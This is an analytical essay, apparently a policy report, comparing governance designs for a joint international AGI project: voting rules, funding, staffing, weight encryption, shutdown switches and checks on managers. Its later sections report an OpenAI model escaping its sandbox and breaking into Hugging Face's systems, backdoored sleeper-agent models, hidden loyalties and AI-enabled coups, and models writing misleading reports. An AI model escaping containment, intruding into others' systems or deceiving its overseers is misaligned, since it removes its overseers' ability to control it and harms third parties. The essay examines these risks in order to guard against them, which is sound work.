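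They recommend a joint undertaking as the legal form. This is a body that the EU can create under its own treaties to run research with governments and companies. EuroHPC is one, now established under *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021). The Commission casts the EU's half of the votes on EuroHPC's governing board, and the participating states share the other half. For some decisions, including buying a supercomputer, each state's votes depend on its contribution to that machine.

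The EU would have half the votes on each machine, and the states that help to pay for it would share the other half in proportion to their contributions. If two states provided 60 and 40 per cent of the states' money, they would have 30 and 20 per cent of the votes, and a state that paid nothing would have none. The EU could block any proposal but could not pass one alone. As in ESA's optional programmes, only participants would vote, but the EU would be a permanent participant with a fixed share.

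According to the Council of the EU (2025), the amendment that added gigafactories to EuroHPC's work also changed the participating states' voting rights in that area to fit their new tasks.

CERN for AI would give the Commission much less power than it has in EuroHPC, although EU money would be one of the project's main sources of funds. The Commission might reasonably ask for more power. The legal form would also put non-EU members at a disadvantage that voting weights cannot remove. EU governments adopt and amend a joint undertaking's founding law in the Council of the EU, where the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada would have no vote even if they were founding members of the institution.

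#### Designs without a voting rule

Abecassis and colleagues want members to oversee the project while its appointed leaders run it. They leave the rest to the founding states, including vote weights, majorities and which decisions count as major. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or people.

Tan and colleagues are equally open. They suggest that the right structure might be a merger like the one that created the modern Airbus, a cooperative like the early Visa, a federation or something new. But they rule out permanent national quotas for contributions, which they fear would let governments put their own companies ahead of the product. The original Airbus partners, by contrast, fixed equal shares for France and Germany. Tan and colleagues also want clear milestones and a plan to shut the project down if it fails, whereas one committed partner could keep an Airbus programme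 going.

Leicht distinguishes core members from other funders, who would have guaranteed access to the models but not full voting rights. He does not say how votes would be divided among the core members. Leaving out the United States does not remove the problem of a dominant member, because the EU's economy is about five times as large as Canada's and Australia's combined. If votes followed economic size, the EU would have more than 80 per cent and could pass anything alone. If the EU, Canada and Australia had one vote each, the two smaller members could commit European money against the EU's wishes. If the 27 EU states voted separately, Canada and Australia would have two votes out of 29.

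Leicht relies more on money to hold the coalition together. Members would commit most of their resources at the start and lose their stake if they left early. This discourages a government from defecting to a better American offer, but it weakens a member that wants to leave because the others are ignoring it.

#### Shares with different votes

Bostrom would separate ownership from control by creating three classes of shares, with one, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The other two classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and the company could allocate the 1,000-vote shares to "key parties". With these illustrative numbers, a shareholder's portion of the votes could differ greatly from their portion of the profits.

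| Class | Votes per share | Number of shares | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 900 | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | 10 | 90 | 9% | 7.6% |
| C | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 84.7% |

Bostrom suggests limiting each country's ownership, perhaps to 20 per cent of the shares. A country that bought 200 class A shares would reach that limit but have less than 2 per cent of the votes, while a country that held all ten class C shares would control the company despite being far below the limit. A cap on ownership therefore protects the other shareholders only if it also applies to votes. Bostrom would like profits and votes to be widely spread, but does not say who would allocate the most powerful shares.

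Even without owning any shares, the host government could block a product, halt development on safety grounds or insist on vetting technical staff. Bostrom wants it to promise not to nationalise the company or force foreign shareholders to sell. Other governments could regulate the company's products at home and, as a last resort, seize data centres on their own territory.

### Who would run the project

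Petropoulos and colleagues give the clearest rules on managers. The board would appoint and, if necessary, replace the executive director, who would choose and dismiss the other directors but need the board's permission to add layers of management. At ITER and ESA, by contrast, the members decide on senior appointments. A director who can pick a team can act faster and has less reason to favor the governments that pay most when filling posts, but the members lose a chance to screen that team.

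In MacAskill's design, the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. The draft treaty makes the choice of company a major decision, but most of the people building the models would then work for the contractor, as early Intelsat's engineers worked for COMSAT. MacAskill gives no rules on their nationality or on any staff the members would employ to supervise them.

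Leicht wants about seven founders from different member countries, chosen for their research judgement and their ability to build large organisations. Each government would appoint a senior "czar", with a team of experts, to deal with the project on its behalf. The czars would stay out of technical work. Leicht does not explain how governments could dismiss a founder. Dismissal would be hard if the project depended on that person to attract researchers.

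Such a project would also have to pay much more than most international organisations do. Leicht estimates that the founders would cost about $2.5 billion in total and that 150 senior researchers would each need $5 million to $8 million a year. EuroHPC adopted restrictive hiring conditions and, according to the EU's auditors, had great difficulty meeting its 2023 recruitment target, reaching a total of 36 staff. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore want competitive salaries and no nationality requirements.

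Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about recruitment. They calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have built careers in American companies, so the number who would join the project may be far smaller than the number it could approach.

None of the proposals reserves posts in proportion to contributions. Leicht's spread of founders across nationalities comes closest.

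### Who would have the models and the information

A vote on deployment is of little use to a member that cannot find out what a model does or that already has a copy. MacAskill would divide the encrypted weights among the founders and give all of them shutdown switches for the data centres. Countries in good standing could use some models through a restricted online service. He does not specify which test results or internal records the board could see.

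CERN for AI would have two levels of access. Full members could see the most sensitive models, while partial members would work on less sensitive research and use products that run on the institution's own computers. Management would report to the board every quarter. Two groups of independent experts would also advise the board, and one would carry out audits and publish parts of the results. Like ITER's independent assessor, the experts would give members a source of information outside management, though more of it would be public.

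Tan and colleagues propose that the partners train a base model together, which national companies or laboratories could then adapt and run as their own versions. This would suit countries that want independence from one another as well as from the United States. But once each had a copy, a later vote to restrict the model would only work if all of them obeyed it.

Abecassis and colleagues propose that members regularly share research findings, but leave open whether the project would license its models, run them centrally or publish them. Licences could go equally to all members or depend on contributions. They point out that AI companies protect their methods mainly through trade secrets, so an agreement that covered only patents would leave out many important methods.

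In Belfield's design, the United States would have the most access. In Bostrom's, shareholders would have a claim on profits but no automatic right to use the technology. The host government might restrict exports, so even a country that owned a fifth of the company could be unable to buy its best model.

### Is shared control too slow?

The main objection to a joint project is that governments decide too slowly for AI. Bostrom doubts that many international organisations could run a competitive project, and expects treaty negotiations to take too long. Tan and colleagues contrast the aircraft industry's decades-long product cycles with AI companies' quarterly releases. At that quarterly pace, a council that met twice a year, as ITER's normally does, would meet once for every two releases. MacAskill supports a joint project but also worries that bureaucracy could cause it to fall behind a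 competitor or mishandle a dangerous system.

Some of the proposers' replies concern how long a project takes to set up. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer a joint undertaking partly because EuroHPC was operating ten months after it was proposed, while a new intergovernmental organisation usually takes years. MacAskill would start with a few founders because a smaller group of governments can agree sooner. Tan and colleagues think two laboratories and a team of ten could produce a first product in three months with about $150,000 worth of computing. However, that product would build on existing open models and be far behind the frontier. Leicht estimates that reaching the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years and doubts that governments will pay.

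A project that starts quickly can still make decisions slowly. To avoid this, MacAskill would let the United States settle ordinary matters. Petropoulos and colleagues would limit the board to strategic questions, while Abecassis and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, and Leicht would give managers wide freedom. These proposals are plausible, but each speeds up decisions by taking them away from the members as a group and giving them to one member or to the managers, which increases one of the two risks of capture.

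MacAskill also argues that a joint project could move more slowly without losing its lead. It could pause for months at a dangerous stage if it pooled enough money and chips to train models three or ten times larger than anyone else would, and if its members stopped competing with it. He would accept earlier AGI in exchange for this control over the pace. The argument depends on rivals staying well behind. Designs without the United States cannot count on such a lead, because Europe, Canada and Australia would start behind the American companies.

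Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the board negotiate in advance how the institution's rules will change when its models reach agreed levels of capability. For example, the institution might add checks before a release or require security clearances. The board would then not have to design these measures in a crisis. This approach works only for dangers that the members have foreseen and can measure.

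Unforeseen decisions would fall to whoever was in charge. Bostrom compares them to a field commander's choices and argues that the faster AI develops, the more the outcome will depend on the values and competence of the people in key positions. If he is right, appointing the project's head should count as a major decision, so that the founders in MacAskill's proposal would have a say in it.

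## Which rules restrain a dominant member

A dominant member can take control of a joint project through its votes, its money, its staff in the project, its knowledge, the sites on its territory or its ability to leave. For each route, the table lists one project that did little to restrain a dominant member and one that restrained it well.

| Route | Weak restraint | Strong restraint |
|---|---|---|
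| Votes | Early Intelsat: the US decided ordinary matters alone | ESA: one vote each, and no member alone can block a two-thirds decision |
| Money | ITER: a member that fails to pay keeps its vote | Intelsat: automatic suspension after three months |
| Posts | Early Intelsat: an American company was the manager | ESA: two thirds of members must approve senior managers |
| Information | Early Intelsat: the American manager had most of the technical knowledge | IAEA: members have no general right to inspection files |
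| Territory | Intelsat: the partners depended on American rockets | Airbus: essential factories in several countries |
| Exit | ESA: a large payer can put its money elsewhere | ITER: a member that leaves still owes its share of construction |

Early Intelsat appears so often in the middle column because American votes, management and know-how reinforced one another. If founders limit only a dominant member's votes, it still has other ways to get what it wants, such as through management and know-how.

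### Votes

A large member can use its votes to impose a decision or to block one, and a rule that prevents the first may not prevent the second. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, describe shared decision-making as a tension between protecting the national veto and surrendering it. There are several positions in between. If a project has nine members, the largest with 60 of the 100 votes and the others with five each, and a decision needs two thirds of the votes, the largest member cannot pass a decision alone but can block one. Where the rules cap the largest member's votes, the other eight share the excess equally, as the other members did in Intelsat.

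| Rule | Partners the largest member needs to pass a decision | Allies it needs to block one |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the votes | 2 | 0 |
| Two thirds, with a cap of 40 votes | 4 | 0 |
| Two thirds, with a cap of 30 votes | 5 | 1 |
| Two thirds, and at least six members | 5 | 0 |
| Two thirds, or any seven members | 2 | 2 |
| Unanimity | 8 | 0 |

Founders can use a head count of members to restrain the largest member in two ways. They can require a minimum number of members to support a decision, in addition to the required share of weighted votes. This stops the largest member from imposing its plans but leaves its veto intact. Or they can let a large enough number of members pass a decision whatever their voting weight, which removes the largest member's veto but does not make it harder for that member to impose its plans. Intelsat's permanent rules used a head count in both ways.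 William MacAskill's design for an AGI project uses only the first, so the United States would keep its veto.

Voting by head count does little harm when members largely agree, but it gives a very small state the same weight as a rich one, so a dominant member has good reason to bring in small friendly states. If three of the eight partners above always followed its lead, it would need only two more votes to reach six.

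A cap on a member's votes ends its power to block alone only if the cap is below the share needed to block, which is just over a third here. The cap of 30 per cent therefore removes that power, while the cap of 40 per cent does not. However, a government that pays 60 per cent of the costs for 30 per cent of the votes may decide to pay less.

Giving every member a veto best protects members from having decisions imposed on them, but it also has the most serious drawback, because any member can hold up the project until it gets a concession. Vetoes make most sense for the few decisions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, since the members could never recall the copies. Giving up vetoes has a drawback too, as major international organisations that let a majority overrule the rest have been more likely to lose members.

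What happens when members fail to agree also matters, as it did at Airbus. If a model in an AI project stayed approved until members with two thirds of the votes withdrew approval, a member with more than a third could single-handedly keep a dangerous model running. If approval instead lapsed every six months unless two thirds renewed it, that member could no longer do so, but it could shut the model down for everyone else.

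A temporary stop would give objectors time to make their case without letting them block the project for long. For example, any three of nine members could suspend a model for two weeks, and the suspension would then end unless a majority extended it. The founders would also have to limit how often the same members could do this.

### Money

A member that withholds its contribution has something close to a veto, and the more it normally pays, the stronger that veto is. If a member that pays 5 per cent of the budget withholds half its contribution, the others can fill the gap by paying 2.6 per cent more. If the member pays 40 per cent, the others must pay a third more.

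Withholding money is also harder to challenge than a formal veto. A government that votes against a proposal does so openly, and the others can ask it why, but one that pays late can blame its parliament or budget calendar. Outsiders still cannot tell which members caused ITER's shortfall in 2026. A veto usually leaves the project unchanged, whereas missing money forces managers to cut something. They have good reason to spare the work that matters to the government that withheld the money, in the hope that it will pay again.

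Suspending a late payer's vote works well against small members, because they lose their say while their missing payments do the project little harm. A member that pays 40 per cent of the budget may not mind losing its vote for a year if its missing payment forces the project to dismiss staff in the meantime. The founders could restrain such a member better by collecting several years' contributions in advance, but members could then no longer discipline bad managers by withholding money. The founders could also limit any member's share of the budget. With a limit of 25 per cent, the project above would shrink to €800 million unless the other members paid more than their €600 million.

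A member can also gain control by giving extra money. *Siloes of influence* (2026), an overview of research on how governments fund and staff international organisations, finds that money reserved for a donor's chosen purposes tends to fragment the organisations' work and make it less efficient. In an AI project, a member could offer extra chips on condition that the staff use them only for research it wants. The members should therefore vote on whether to accept such gifts, as they would on spending their own money.

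### Posts and nationality

Governments compete hard for senior posts because they expect their nationals in those posts to help them. There is good evidence about who gets the posts, but much less about what appointees do in them.

Yearbooks for 1947 to 2007 list who held about 80 senior posts in the United Nations Secretariat each year. Differences in the dues countries owe account for 70 per cent of the variation in their shares of these posts, while differences in population account for only 11 per cent. Small, rich democracies did best for their size. Sweden, with 0.1 per cent of the world's population, held 4.3 per cent of the posts from 1950 onwards. Diplomacy seems to have helped too. When a country's share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point, its share of senior posts typically rose by 0.6 or 0.7 points, after allowing for wealth and military spending.

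These figures cannot show whether countries win posts through their UN dues or their general economic strength, because dues are almost exactly proportional to the size of a country's economy. They also do not show that officials favoured their own countries.

UN staffing figures suggest that a limit on one nationality would be easy to get around. Americans held over 30 per cent of the senior posts in the UN's early years, but most of the posts they later lost went to citizens of countries that had been close American allies in 1950. In 2007 Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand still held 47 per cent of the senior posts, though they had only 12 per cent of the world's population. But the allies became less useful to Washington as their votes in the General Assembly moved away from American positions, especially after 1980.

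The poorest countries, like powerful ones, can have more staff in international organisations than expected. Parizek, in *International Organisations' Quest for Information*, compared the number of staff from each country at the IMF, the World Health Organization (WHO) and two other UN bodies with the official targets. Rich countries had by far the most staff, but the poorest countries also exceeded their targets, most clearly at the WHO and least at the IMF. *Control, soft information, and the politics of international organizations staffing* (2017) finds a similar pattern across 19 UN bodies. The proposed explanation is that powerful states want control, while the organisations need "soft information", meaning knowledge of how a country works that outsiders cannot easily get from documents.

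*Geographic Representation and Information Capacity in International Organizations* (Roberts 2025) found that when the European Commission's economics department employed more people from a member state, its forecasts for that state became more accurate. In a joint AI project, a strict limit on Americans would likewise reduce the project's competence as well as American influence, because people who have worked at leading American laboratories know things about training large models that are not in published papers.

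A country seems to gain other posts when one of its nationals holds the top job. At 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, a country with 100 professional staff could expect about 104 a year later if one of its nationals was head or deputy head, and about 120 after five years. This estimate compares the same country in the same agency over time, so a lasting advantage, such as having helped to found the agency, cannot explain the increase. For rich countries, the effect weakened after 2010. Powerful countries have also been better at winning the top job in organisations that choose their head by majority vote, which is an argument for requiring broader agreement on that appointment.

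The best evidence that an official's nationality can change decisions comes from the European Union. Gehring and Schneider (2018), in *Towards the Greater Good?*, studied the commissioners for agriculture, who have sole responsibility for the fund that makes up the largest part of the EU budget. When a country provided the commissioner, its share of the whole budget rose by one percentage point on average, worth €850 million a year. These countries' shares had not been rising beforehand, so the appointment probably caused the increase. But commissioners are politicians, and most international officials have much less power over how money is spent.

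Heinzel (2021), in *Divided loyalties?*, studied more ordinary staff, using over 50,000 contracts from 1,729 World Bank projects between 2000 and 2017. He compared contracts under the same project supervisor at home and abroad. Local companies were 19 to 21 percentage points more likely to win a contract when the supervisor worked at home, or about 6 points more likely after he allowed for conditions in each country and year.

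The bidding was no less open when supervisors worked in their own countries, so this may not be favouritism. In most of Heinzel's calculations, procedures that restrict competition were 7 to 8 points less common in these cases, and in the strictest calculation there was no clear difference. He concludes that supervisors used their local knowledge to find good suppliers. That is plausible, but an official can also steer an apparently open competition, and Heinzel could identify the nationality of only about half of all supervisors. He also studied people working in the countries that received the loans, so his results are weak evidence about Americans working for an organisation that the United States dominates.

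Officials' own accounts are fairly reassuring. Mele, Anderfuhren-Biget and Varone surveyed 1,400 people at two UN humanitarian organisations and found that conflicts of interest were less frequent at higher grades, partly because national identity faded as people absorbed the organisation's culture. Senior staff may also report fewer conflicts because they are more reluctant to admit to them.

Together, these studies suggest that nationality matters most when one person has sole control over something valuable. A quota for the whole staff would therefore restrain a dominant member less than shared control over a few key posts would. *Keeping tabs on your cooperating partners* (2018) compares international organisations with coalition governments, in which a junior minister from one party can watch a senior minister from another. An AI project could likewise require two people from different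 countries to approve any access to the weights, and give its security chief a deputy from a country with different interests.

This would not stop quieter forms of influence. In *Behind closed doors* (2024), UN officials describe governments using money, social networks and the grooming of candidates through education and training to shape appointments. These methods also affect who sees sensitive information, and they work whatever the appointee's nationality.

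### Territory

A host government has always been able to seize a joint project's buildings, but it seldom gained a finished product that way. If France took over the ITER site, it would have an incomplete reactor and still need parts and experts from other members. If Germany had seized the Airbus plant in Hamburg, it would have had fuselages without wings. But a government that seizes a data centre holding a trained model may get the entire product in working order. It can copy the weights to its own computers, and the model can then do some of the work of the foreign staff who leave.

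The host may be able to take control through its own laws, without sending soldiers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might use the Defense Production Act to bring AI development under its control. The act allows the government to compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and to control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. The government might therefore claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, without nationalising any company. Lawyers dispute whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts. The paper is about a purely American project, but a joint project that hired an American company could be exposed to the same law.

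#### Splitting the key

If technically feasible, MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, would let the founders decrypt the weights only if two thirds of them (six of the nine) agreed. Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir devised in 1979, can enforce such a rule mathematically. It is simplest to split the decryption key rather than the weights, because the key is far smaller.

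The simplest case is a rule that any two of three people can recover the key. If the key is 7, a computer picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It gives the first person the point (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read the key, 7, where it crosses *x* = 0. One person alone has a single point, and lines through that point can cross *x* = 0 at any value, so that person learns nothing about the key.

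With six of nine, the procedure is the same but the line becomes a more complicated curve:

1. A computer encrypts the weights with a random key, *K*.
2. It picks five random numbers, *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>5</sub>, and forms the curve *y* = *K* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*² + *a*<sub>3</sub>*x*³ + *a*<sub>4</sub>*x*⁴ + *a*<sub>5</sub>*x*⁵. In practice it uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the shares leak no clues about the key.
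3. It gives each founder one point on the curve, for *x* = 1 to 9, and erases the key and the five numbers.
4. Any six founders can combine their points. Only one curve of this kind passes through six points, so they can work out its value at *x* = 0, which is *K*.
5. Five founders cannot, because for every possible key there is a curve that fits their five points.

Any of 84 different groups of six founders could unlock the weights. The project could still recover the weights if three founders lost their shares or refused to cooperate, but any four could keep them locked by withholding their shares.

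This arrangement does not match MacAskill's voting rule. The United States could veto deployment in a vote but would hold only one of the nine shares, so six other founders could unlock the model without it and run the model on computers outside the United States. The project could prevent this by adding a second layer of encryption with a key that only the United States held, but the United States could then also lock everyone else out.

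A greater weakness is that the weights must normally be decrypted before the model can run. Six founders might, for instance, approve using the model for medical research and send the key to a data centre in Texas. The full weights would then be in the memory of machines in the United States, and whoever controlled those machines might be able to copy them. The other founders could not then stop the copy from being used by withdrawing their consent. The same problem arises during training, because the weights are on the machines before anyone has encrypted them.

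Some chips can keep data encrypted outside the processor and block unapproved software. This makes copying the model harder, but a government with physical possession of the chips, expert engineers and plenty of time might defeat the protection. The founders could also keep half the model in North America and half in Europe, so that neither site ever had all the weights. Data takes about 30 milliseconds to travel 6,000 kilometres by cable, and each token (a word or part of a word) would need a round trip across the Atlantic. That would limit a single answer to about 16 tokens a second, which is tolerable for conversation but slow for long chains of reasoning.

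#### Half the computing power and nine switches

MacAskill would place half the project's computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, because electricity is generally cheaper in the United States and Washington would be more likely to join. But he also wants the project's training runs to be three to ten times as large as they would otherwise be. Half the computing power could support runs 1.5 to 5 times that baseline, so the United States could leave with its half and still have a formidable programme, even without the computers its companies own.

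The other founders would together have as much computing power as the American half. This would be a deterrent if they stayed united and could unlock the weights. But eight governments would have to coordinate, while the United States could act alone.

MacAskill intends the founders' shutdown switches to guard against an American takeover but does not specify how many founders must act together to use them. The draft treaty in the same document keeps the equal division of computing power but leaves out the switches and the encrypted weights.

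A switch that lets one founder shut down a data centre alone is a veto over the whole project's operation. A small member could threaten to use it during an important training run unless it got a larger share of the profits. The United States would also have switches for the data centres abroad. It could disconnect the switches at its own sites, where it controls the buildings, and then shut down the half of the project hosted by the other members.

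Requiring several founders to act together makes both kinds of abuse harder but slows the response in an emergency. In the illustration below, the eight other founders hold shutdown switches for the American data centres. Each has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly using its switch in any year, through error, hacking or politics, and a 70 per cent chance of responding within an hour when a shutdown is needed.

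| Founders who must act | Chance of a needless shutdown in a year | Chance of a shutdown within the hour when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 15% | Almost 100% |
| 3 of 8 | At most 0.04% | 99% |
| 6 of 8 | Practically zero | 55% |

The probabilities are invented, and governments do not act independently of one another. In a diplomatic crisis, several might panic together, or all might wait for another to act first. Even so, requiring two or three founders to act together removes most of the danger of one founder misusing the switch, with little delay. Six, the number needed to unlock the weights, would be too many in an emergency.

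A switch that sends a stop command is also easy to defeat, because the host can cut the cable. It would be safer for the machines to run only while they kept receiving permission from abroad. Cutting the cable would then shut them down, but so would an ordinary network failure. Neither kind of switch would help if the host had already copied the weights to other machines.

### Exit and outside power

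The strongest objection to all these rules is that they are weakest against the member that most needs restraining. A sufficiently powerful member can ignore them, because nobody can force a superpower to comply, for example by returning a data centre. If it can build the technology alone, the other members will often give way before it breaks any rule.

Arias, Carnegie and Clark (2026), in *Politicizing the Global Bureaucracy*, offer some indirect support for this view. They study more than 1,600 senior appointments to the UN system between 1950 and 2022 and find that populist governments are more likely to send under-qualified representatives, but only if their countries are powerful. Their explanation is that weak states need skilled diplomats to get results, while international organisations depend on powerful states' money and support and will defer to them regardless of whom they send.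 The appointments fit this explanation but do not prove it, because they don't show whether the organisations gave those governments what they wanted.

The objection is especially strong for AI. A member that left ITER would have to build much of a reactor from scratch, but the United States could leave a joint AI project and rely on its own companies. If it also had a copy of the joint model, it would lose little by leaving.

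However, the other members would have power outside the project. MacAskill suggests that they could refuse to supply chips or chipmaking machines, supply China instead, close their markets to American AI or stop their citizens from working on American projects. These threats work best before the United States has what it needs. A ban on exporting chipmaking machines doesn't affect chips already installed, so it might take months or years to hurt. The other members would keep more leverage by delivering chips and equipment in stages, with each stage conditional on compliance with the treaty.

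Internal rules can make such threats more credible by defining a breach and making it visible. If one government is legally allowed to hold all the weights, it can take control through a series of ordinary management decisions, and the others may never agree on when to object. If any use of the weights requires six founders and two officials of different nationalities, that government has to steal a key, tamper with the machines or order its nationals to break their contracts to take control. This requires more people, any of whom might refuse or warn the other governments. A public breach would also help those governments justify costly sanctions to their voters.

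Rules of this kind have influenced powerful states before. The United States kept its promise to renegotiate Intelsat's rules, and gave up its veto, while it still needed the other members' ground stations. The IAEA's findings in 2003 denied the United States the agency's endorsement for invading Iraq, though they did not stop the invasion.

These examples also show that exposing a breach helps only while the other members can still respond in a way that hurts the member responsible. If a dominant member already had a capable model, enough chips to run it and no further need for its partners' engineers, the partners would know that it had broken the rules but might have nothing left to withhold.

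## Which rules restrain a management group

At ITER, at Airbus and in Europe's early rocket programme, governments or their companies gave central managers little authority at first, then gave them more after the work stalled or nobody could control its cost. A joint AI project would probably make the same change faster, because its managers would have to make technical choices every day and a council of governments could not vote on each one.

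The members would then need a way to find out what a strong director-general was doing in time to act on it. Several checks could help, but each has a weakness, usually that some person or body can withhold the findings from those who could act on them.

### What each check can find, and who can suppress it

| Check | What it can find or prevent | Who can weaken or suppress it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for the director-general | Finds nothing, but forces a decision on a known date | Members that want to keep the director-general |
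| Council approval of senior posts | A director-general promoting personal allies | The director-general, who picks the candidates |
| Assessor with full access to records | Bad leadership, concealed delays | The council, if it alone gets the report |
| Auditors from every member | Misused or idle money | Managers who hold back documents |
| Separating manager from supplier | Inflated prices, biased choice of contractor | The supplier, which keeps the cost records |
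| Staff channel to the governing body | Plans that have left no trace in the records | Managers who decide whose contract to renew |

Fixed terms are a slow way to restrain a director-general. One who escaped the council's control in the second year of a five-year term would have three years left, enough time for several generations of AI models. Renewable terms are an even weaker restraint, as Sigvard Eklund's twenty years as head of the IAEA showed.

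Like ESA, an AI project should require its council's approval to dismiss senior managers as well as to appoint them. If the director-general could dismiss the head of safety without that approval, the members' care in choosing that person would matter little.

ITER's Council restricted the circulation of the blunt 2013 assessment. A treaty could instead require that each assessment go to every member's parliament after, say, 60 days, leaving out only the passages that two thirds of the members had voted to keep secret.

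Auditors from every member make it hard for managers to show different accounts to different governments. But ITER has such auditors, and Euratom still had to ask management in 2025 whether it was holding unspent money. In an AI project, the accounts could also fail to show how managers used the most important resource, computing power. Managers who diverted 2 per cent of a million-chip cluster would have 20,000 chips for their own purposes, and the electricity bill would stay the same, so auditors would have to check what the chips had been used for.

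COMSAT's double role and the hidden costs at Airbus show what can go wrong when the supplier is also the manager. An AI project would have a similar conflict if the team that trained a model also wrote the safety report on which its release depended. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that one team estimate the risk of catastrophe, another work to reduce it, and internal auditors examine how the project manages risk. Most of her proposals would also suit a joint project.

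One restraint is a channel through which technical staff can dispute a safety decision and get a ruling on it. A surrogate would argue the case so that the person who raised it could stay anonymous. This protection is weak in a small team, because managers can guess who complained if only four people ran the test in question.

Urgent warnings need a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to carry news of imminent threats to the President and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. By 1979 an automated system was delivering each message to all its recipients at once, so none of them could keep it from the others. But only the National Security Agency could transmit a message, so it could have held one back. In a joint project,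 warnings should go to every member automatically, without passing through the director-general's office.

An effective staff channel would also expose useful disobedience, such as Roger Béteille's undisclosed work on the first Airbus.

### When AI does the staff's work

ITER's managers could not secretly build a reactor for their own purposes. They would need thousands of engineers, welders and inspectors in the members' agencies and factories, any of whom might refuse or tell their government. If each person who must know about a plan independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that *n* people all keep quiet is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>.

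| People who must know | Chance that at least one exposes the plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% |

A plan that needs a thousand people is much harder to hide than one that needs ten, even though the 1 per cent figure is invented and colleagues influence one another.

AI reduces the number of people needed to carry out a plan. AI systems now write most of the leading laboratories' code and do a growing share of their research. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI set 10,000 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. That is about nine times the number of staff at ITER.

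AI agents can refuse orders too, but copies of one model have the same training and tend to react alike, so they are a poor substitute for 10,000 people with separate judgement. The person who gave the order may also be the only one who learns of the refusal, and can then reword the order, retrain the model or try a different one.

National balance among the staff would therefore protect the members of a joint AI project less than it does at ITER or the IAEA. A project could balance 1,000 posts perfectly among its members while the six people able to change the models' training all came from one country or had worked at the same company. Those six people's instructions to the models would matter more than the nationalities of the other staff.

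AI could also help the members supervise their managers. A model could automatically report certain orders to every member, and unlike human staff, it would have no career for managers to threaten. But managers might be able to retrain it, so this safeguard depends on who controls training.

### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that the same loss of human labour could let a small group seize a whole country. Anyone trying to seize power has usually needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least not to resist. Advanced AI could remove that need in three ways. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into AI systems, which would behave normally until they had a chance to help that person take power. Or a few people could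 have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Managers of a joint project could do serious harm with much less. They might be able to escape their council's control with only models that wrote misleading progress reports and left out awkward test results.

The argument about openly loyal systems assumes that leaders can do without people and that the systems will obey. Leaders can already do without many software workers, but data centres still need technicians, electricity and new chips. The members could stop a rebellious management group by cutting the power, if the host government were willing.

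The AI also might not obey the managers. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) as the only protection against harm during research, 日本時事新聞 reports. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone planning a takeover would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, with few people to keep it under control, which would make it easier for the AI to take power for itself. This risk might deter a careful manager, but it would not protect the other members from a reckless one.

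Hidden loyalties are harder to assess, because a successful one would leave little evidence. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave a particular year, and later safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A loyalty to one person would be much harder to create, since it would have to work in situations nobody had foreseen and pass from one model to the next. Whoever created it would also have to hide it from colleagues, which becomes easier as AI writes more of the code and people read less of it.

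Exclusive access already exists in a mild form. OpenAI's staff use new models before the public does, and the model mainly responsible for the July break-in was a research model that the company did not plan to release. It is much less certain that such a lead would be enough to seize power. Outsiders with models only three months older might be able to defend themselves, but a three-month lead would matter far more if AI were speeding up its own development.

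### Rules for training, access and inspection

The members could respond by controlling what managers train, which instructions they give the models, and who can see and use the results.

Hastings-Woodhouse would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse new training runs and any expansion of a system's permissions. The board would also limit what AI could do in the project's own research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, similarly argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. However, OpenAI still treats a full safety case (a complete, evidence-based argument about the risks) as a goal.

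The founders would have to define a new run carefully. In 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's rules required new safety tests each time effective compute doubled. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a treaty required members' approval at each doubling, but managers measured each increase from the previous model, two increases of 90 per cent would produce a model with 3.6 times the original effective compute without any vote. The treaty should require managers to measure growth from the last model that the members approved.

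The members should also approve changes to the guiding document, which sets out how a model should behave and which developers use in training. In William MacAskill's design, the AI's values and rules already count as a major decision. But managers might not use the approved text, so inspectors would need to compare it with the training material and then test the finished model.

Managers can also change a model's behaviour without training it, by giving it standing instructions. For example, an instruction to leave a delay out of reports to the council would keep the members from learning about it. The approval rule should therefore cover standing instructions to any model with wide access to the project's systems. In an emergency managers would have to act before getting approval, so the treaty could let them change an instruction immediately. The change would lapse after a week unless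 the members approved it.

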